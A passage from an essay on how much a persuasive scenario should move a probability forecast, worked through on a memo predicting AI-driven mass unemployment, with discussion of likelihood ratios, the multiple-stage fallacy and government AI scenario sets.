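Suppose another reader has only the memo. He thinks there is a 90% chance that AI agents will keep improving, a 70% chance that companies will then use them to replace office workers, and a 60% chance that the lost wages will then set off a slump of that size. Multiplying these gives him 38%. But to get from 7% to 38%, the forecaster would need a likelihood ratio of about 8, meaning the memo would have to be about eight times as likely to appear in a world heading for 10% unemployment as in one that isn't. Working backward like this quickly shows how strong the evidence from a story would have to be to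 justify a forecast.

Markets put a number on the memo as well. Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events, reported about a month after publication that traders had raised the chance of a "Citrini scenario" from around 10% to over 30%. The rules of the bet, which appear in Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*, require three of these five things before July 2028:

- unemployment above 10%
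- a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500
- a fall of more than 10% in house prices within a year, in any one of six large cities
- labor's share of national income below 50%
- a fall in consumer prices over a year

The bet could pay out with unemployment at 6% or fail with unemployment at 11%, so 30% is an estimate for a different question, and the forecaster would be wrong to replace her 7.6% with it. It might still be a reason to look again at the collapse of the investment boom, which would cause several of the five at once.

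### What to watch

If the memo's story is right, graduates should be among the first to lose their jobs, because it begins with office workers, many of whom have degrees. Unemployment among people with at least a bachelor's degree was 2.4% in November 2026, down from 2.9% a year before. The forecaster writes down a test: will that rate be above 4% by June 2027?

She thinks a graduate unemployment rate above 4% has a 60% chance if total unemployment is on its way past 10%. She doesn't go higher because a sudden shock in 2028 would come without warning. If total unemployment is going to stay below 10%, she gives such a rate a 5% chance, since an ordinary recession could also cause it. This one government statistic could change her forecast more than any essay. A rate above 4% would have a likelihood ratio of 12 and raise her forecast from 7.6% to about 50%. A lower rate would have a ratio of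 0.42 and reduce her forecast to about 3%.

She should write the test down before the figures come in. Otherwise she may decide in June that a rate of 3.2% supports the story she already favors.

Many figures quoted in the debate over AI and jobs fit more than one story. *AI, work and the next downturn* (2026), on the personal website AI, Work and the Economy, reports that labor's share of US business output is the lowest since records began in 1947. That share would fall if AI were replacing workers, but also in a boom in which profits grew faster than wages. The site also reports that health care and social assistance provided 107% of net job growth in the two years to August 2026, which means that employment in all other sectors combined fell slightly. But an aging population needs more care whether or not AI is taking jobs elsewhere.

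The forecast should also account for the time left. If unemployment is still below 5% at the end of 2027, the memo's scenario will require a rise of more than five points in six months. Since 1948, that has happened only during the pandemic. The probability should then be 1% or 2%, even if nobody has found a flaw in the memo.

### Judging whether a story is cheap

The likelihood ratio of 1.1 was a judgment, and there are a few ways to make it less arbitrary.

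A forecaster can test how easy a story is to match by writing rival stories and comparing the time they took with the time the original would have taken the same person. Her rivals may be worse than she thinks, so she can also show the original and a rival to a few people who haven't seen either, without telling them which is hers, and ask which is more convincing. If they split evenly, the original is easy to match. If nearly everyone prefers the original, either she wrote a poor rival or the original is hard to match, and someone else should try writing one before she decides.

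Reversing the ending is easier for a forecast than for an explanation, since nobody knows yet which ending is true. The forecaster keeps the memo's opening, in which AI makes office work much cheaper, and tries to get from there to low unemployment. Citadel's rebuttal did roughly this. Comparing the two versions shows what each has to assume, which here is mainly what the owners of AI do with their gains. Neither ending is hard to reach, so the memo is weak evidence for its ending, but the comparison has turned up an assumption that somebody can check.

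A language model can write both versions in a minute, so a polished scenario may no longer show that somebody spent weeks thinking about it. The model will write a fluent story for almost any ending, including silly ones, so the fact that it wrote one is not evidence for the ending. It is more useful to ask the model which known facts count against each version. Falling unemployment among graduates counts against a story that ends above 10%, and labor's falling share of income counts against a story in which AI changes little. The forecaster can then check those facts herself and judge which version fits them worse.

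The rival stories a model writes are also less independent than they look. The model has probably read the famous scenarios and the replies to them, so ten of its stories may be variations on two or three. Its stories also depend on the material people give it. On *AI, Work and the Economy*, Claude writes a regular assessment of the economy, and in October it described the labor market as "quiet on the surface but hollow underneath". It worked from 100 items that the site had flagged, and the site's own view is that AI has been displacing work for two to four years. Claude may depart from that view, and the site publishes how the assessment changes, which is more than most commentators do. Still, a different set of 100 items could have produced a different description.

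The same site has its own model, in which 24% of the workforce is out of work by mid-2032. That figure assumes a stock market bust the size of the dot-com crash, today's policies, and a certain pace of automation. At two slower paces, which the site takes from jobs data, the figure is 16% or 18%. These figures are useful for seeing what could happen after a bust, but someone who wants a forecast has to multiply them by the chance of the bust.

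There is some evidence that models forecast better when they tell stories. In 2024 the economists Van Pham and Scott Cunningham asked ChatGPT about events in 2022, after its training data ended. GPT-4 did much better on questions such as who would win the Oscars when they asked for a scene in which the result was announced than when they asked for a prediction. The stories probably helped by getting around the model's trained reluctance to make predictions, rather than by improving its reasoning. It's also hard to rule out that some information from after the training cutoff had reached the model.

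Adding a single sentence changed the models' probabilities in Cho and Koshiyama's tests, so a forecaster who wants a probability from a model should probably ask for it in a conversation that doesn't include the story.

### Too many cautious steps

The procedure can also push a forecast too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. An even chance of clearing each hurdle gave Trump about a 2% chance of winning the nomination, and he won it the following year.

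Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, used this case to describe what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes almost any outcome look very unlikely by splitting it into many necessary steps, giving each a cautious probability and multiplying. People tend to judge each step as if the earlier ones hadn't happened, though a candidate who has passed five stages is stronger than he seemed at the start. They also avoid probabilities close to 100% and forget that the outcome may happen in other ways.

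The forecaster's 3% for the office-worker story could have this problem. Suppose she splits the story into five steps: AI agents become good enough, companies adopt them quickly, they cut staff instead of producing more, the people who lose their jobs can't find new ones, and the government fails to prop up spending. If she gives each step 40%, she gets 1%. But if agents have become good enough and companies have adopted them within months, things are moving fast, and the later steps are more likely. If she gives the five steps 40%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 60%, she gets 6%.

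Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI systems could cause a catastrophe shows how sensitive a product of probabilities is to its inputs. He multiplied six probabilities (65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%) and got about 5%. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five would have given 12%, and subtracting ten would have given 2%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

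The conjunction rule still holds despite Yudkowsky's label, and people also overestimate the probability of chains of likely steps. So a forecaster can err in either direction, and calling an unwelcome product of probabilities a "fallacy" doesn't show whether it is too high or too low.

A better check is to break the alternatives into steps too. There were 17 well-known candidates for the Republican nomination. If each had faced six hurdles at even odds, their chances would have added up to 27%, although somebody had to win. A forecaster who breaks "unemployment passes 10%" into steps and gives each a cautious probability can do the same for "unemployment stays below 10%". If the two results add up to far less than 100%, the probabilities were too low.

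### When discounting stories favors no change

Someone who gives every story a likelihood ratio of 1 keeps her prior, which in practice often means expecting next year to look like this one. But "little will change" is also a story, and one of the easiest to tell. Superforecasters, who are good at resisting stories, were among those who most underestimated recent progress in AI.

For a question about AI's abilities, the remedy is to use the trend as the base rate instead of the current level. Unemployment is harder because it is trending down while AI's abilities rise steeply, and we have no record of how quickly gains in those abilities raise unemployment. In the example, all of that uncertainty is in the 3% given to the office-worker story. If the forecaster raised it to 10% and lowered the probability of slow adoption by the same amount, her estimate after reading the memo would be 15%,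 not 7.6%. If she instead raised the memo's likelihood ratio from 1.1 to 1.3, her estimate would rise only to 9%.

People who disagree about the memo would therefore do better to argue about how fast companies replace staff once AI can do the work. That question is worth asking regardless of the memo, and there is evidence on it from earlier automation and from the firms that use AI most.

### What else a story is good for

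A story can be useful even when its likelihood ratio is 1. During the half hour of writing, the forecaster found a possibility she might have missed, that AI could take many jobs without a visible rise in the unemployment rate. She found it because she had to say where the people who lost their jobs would go, not because the story's ending was persuasive.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing a plan for advanced AI by trying to write a plausible scenario in which the plan makes things better. For a retraining program, one of its examples, the writer has to name the new jobs, count them, and say how long it will be before AI can do those as well. Retraining sounds sensible because people who lost jobs to earlier machines found new ones, but these details may show that the plan wouldn't work.

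The group says its own plans changed this way. In one of its scenarios, the United States and China agree to pause AI development. The group realized that neither country would have a good way to check the other's compliance, so it added a crash program to develop the technology for doing so. Its other test is to ask whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interest. One reader objected that some leaders act on whim or pride, so assuming rational governments can make a scenario unrealistic.

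The group accepts that the test works in only one direction. If a plan's supporters can't write any plausible story in which it works, that is a bad sign, especially since stories are usually easy to write. If they can, the plan has only met a minimum standard. The group also warns that a scenario doesn't show which parts its authors are sure of, and that writing one in great detail can lead them to overrate it. The experiments on explaining and imagining events would predict this overrating.

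Governments use several scenarios at once to test policies. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published on 15 June, describes five:

| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Losses in certain sectors and roles |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Considerable losses |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Many new roles, and an economic boom |
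| Transformation Economy | Continues | Widespread losses, with profits going mostly abroad |
| Take-Off | Accelerates sharply | Widespread losses |

The method goes back to a first set of scenarios from 2023. The office took five important uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate, and gave each two extreme outcomes, making 32 combinations. It removed the inconsistent ones, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative among the remaining 13. The new set uses six uncertainties, with job losses now separate from how widely people use AI.

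The office says that its scenarios are not predictions and that estimating their likelihood is outside its scope. Three of the five include considerable or widespread job losses, but this is not evidence that the chance of such losses is 60%, because the experts chose the scenarios to be different from one another. The scenarios also overlap, and they leave out anything the UK government might do in response, which a forecast would have to include.

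Scenarios are well suited to questions such as whether to spend more on retraining. In Slow Burn, only certain jobs are lost, so retraining can help people move into others. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so retraining people for another kind of office work would waste money. Higher unemployment benefits would help in both scenarios. An official who doesn't know which future is coming might therefore prefer benefits, or set up retraining so that she can stop it quickly.

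Goodwin and Wright give similar advice for rare events, whose probabilities nobody can estimate well. They advise organizations to protect themselves against the bad ones and stay able to profit from the good ones. They also warn that people who write scenarios tend to anchor them in current conditions and media concerns. Scenarios written in late 2026 will probably include plenty of AI and may leave out pandemics.
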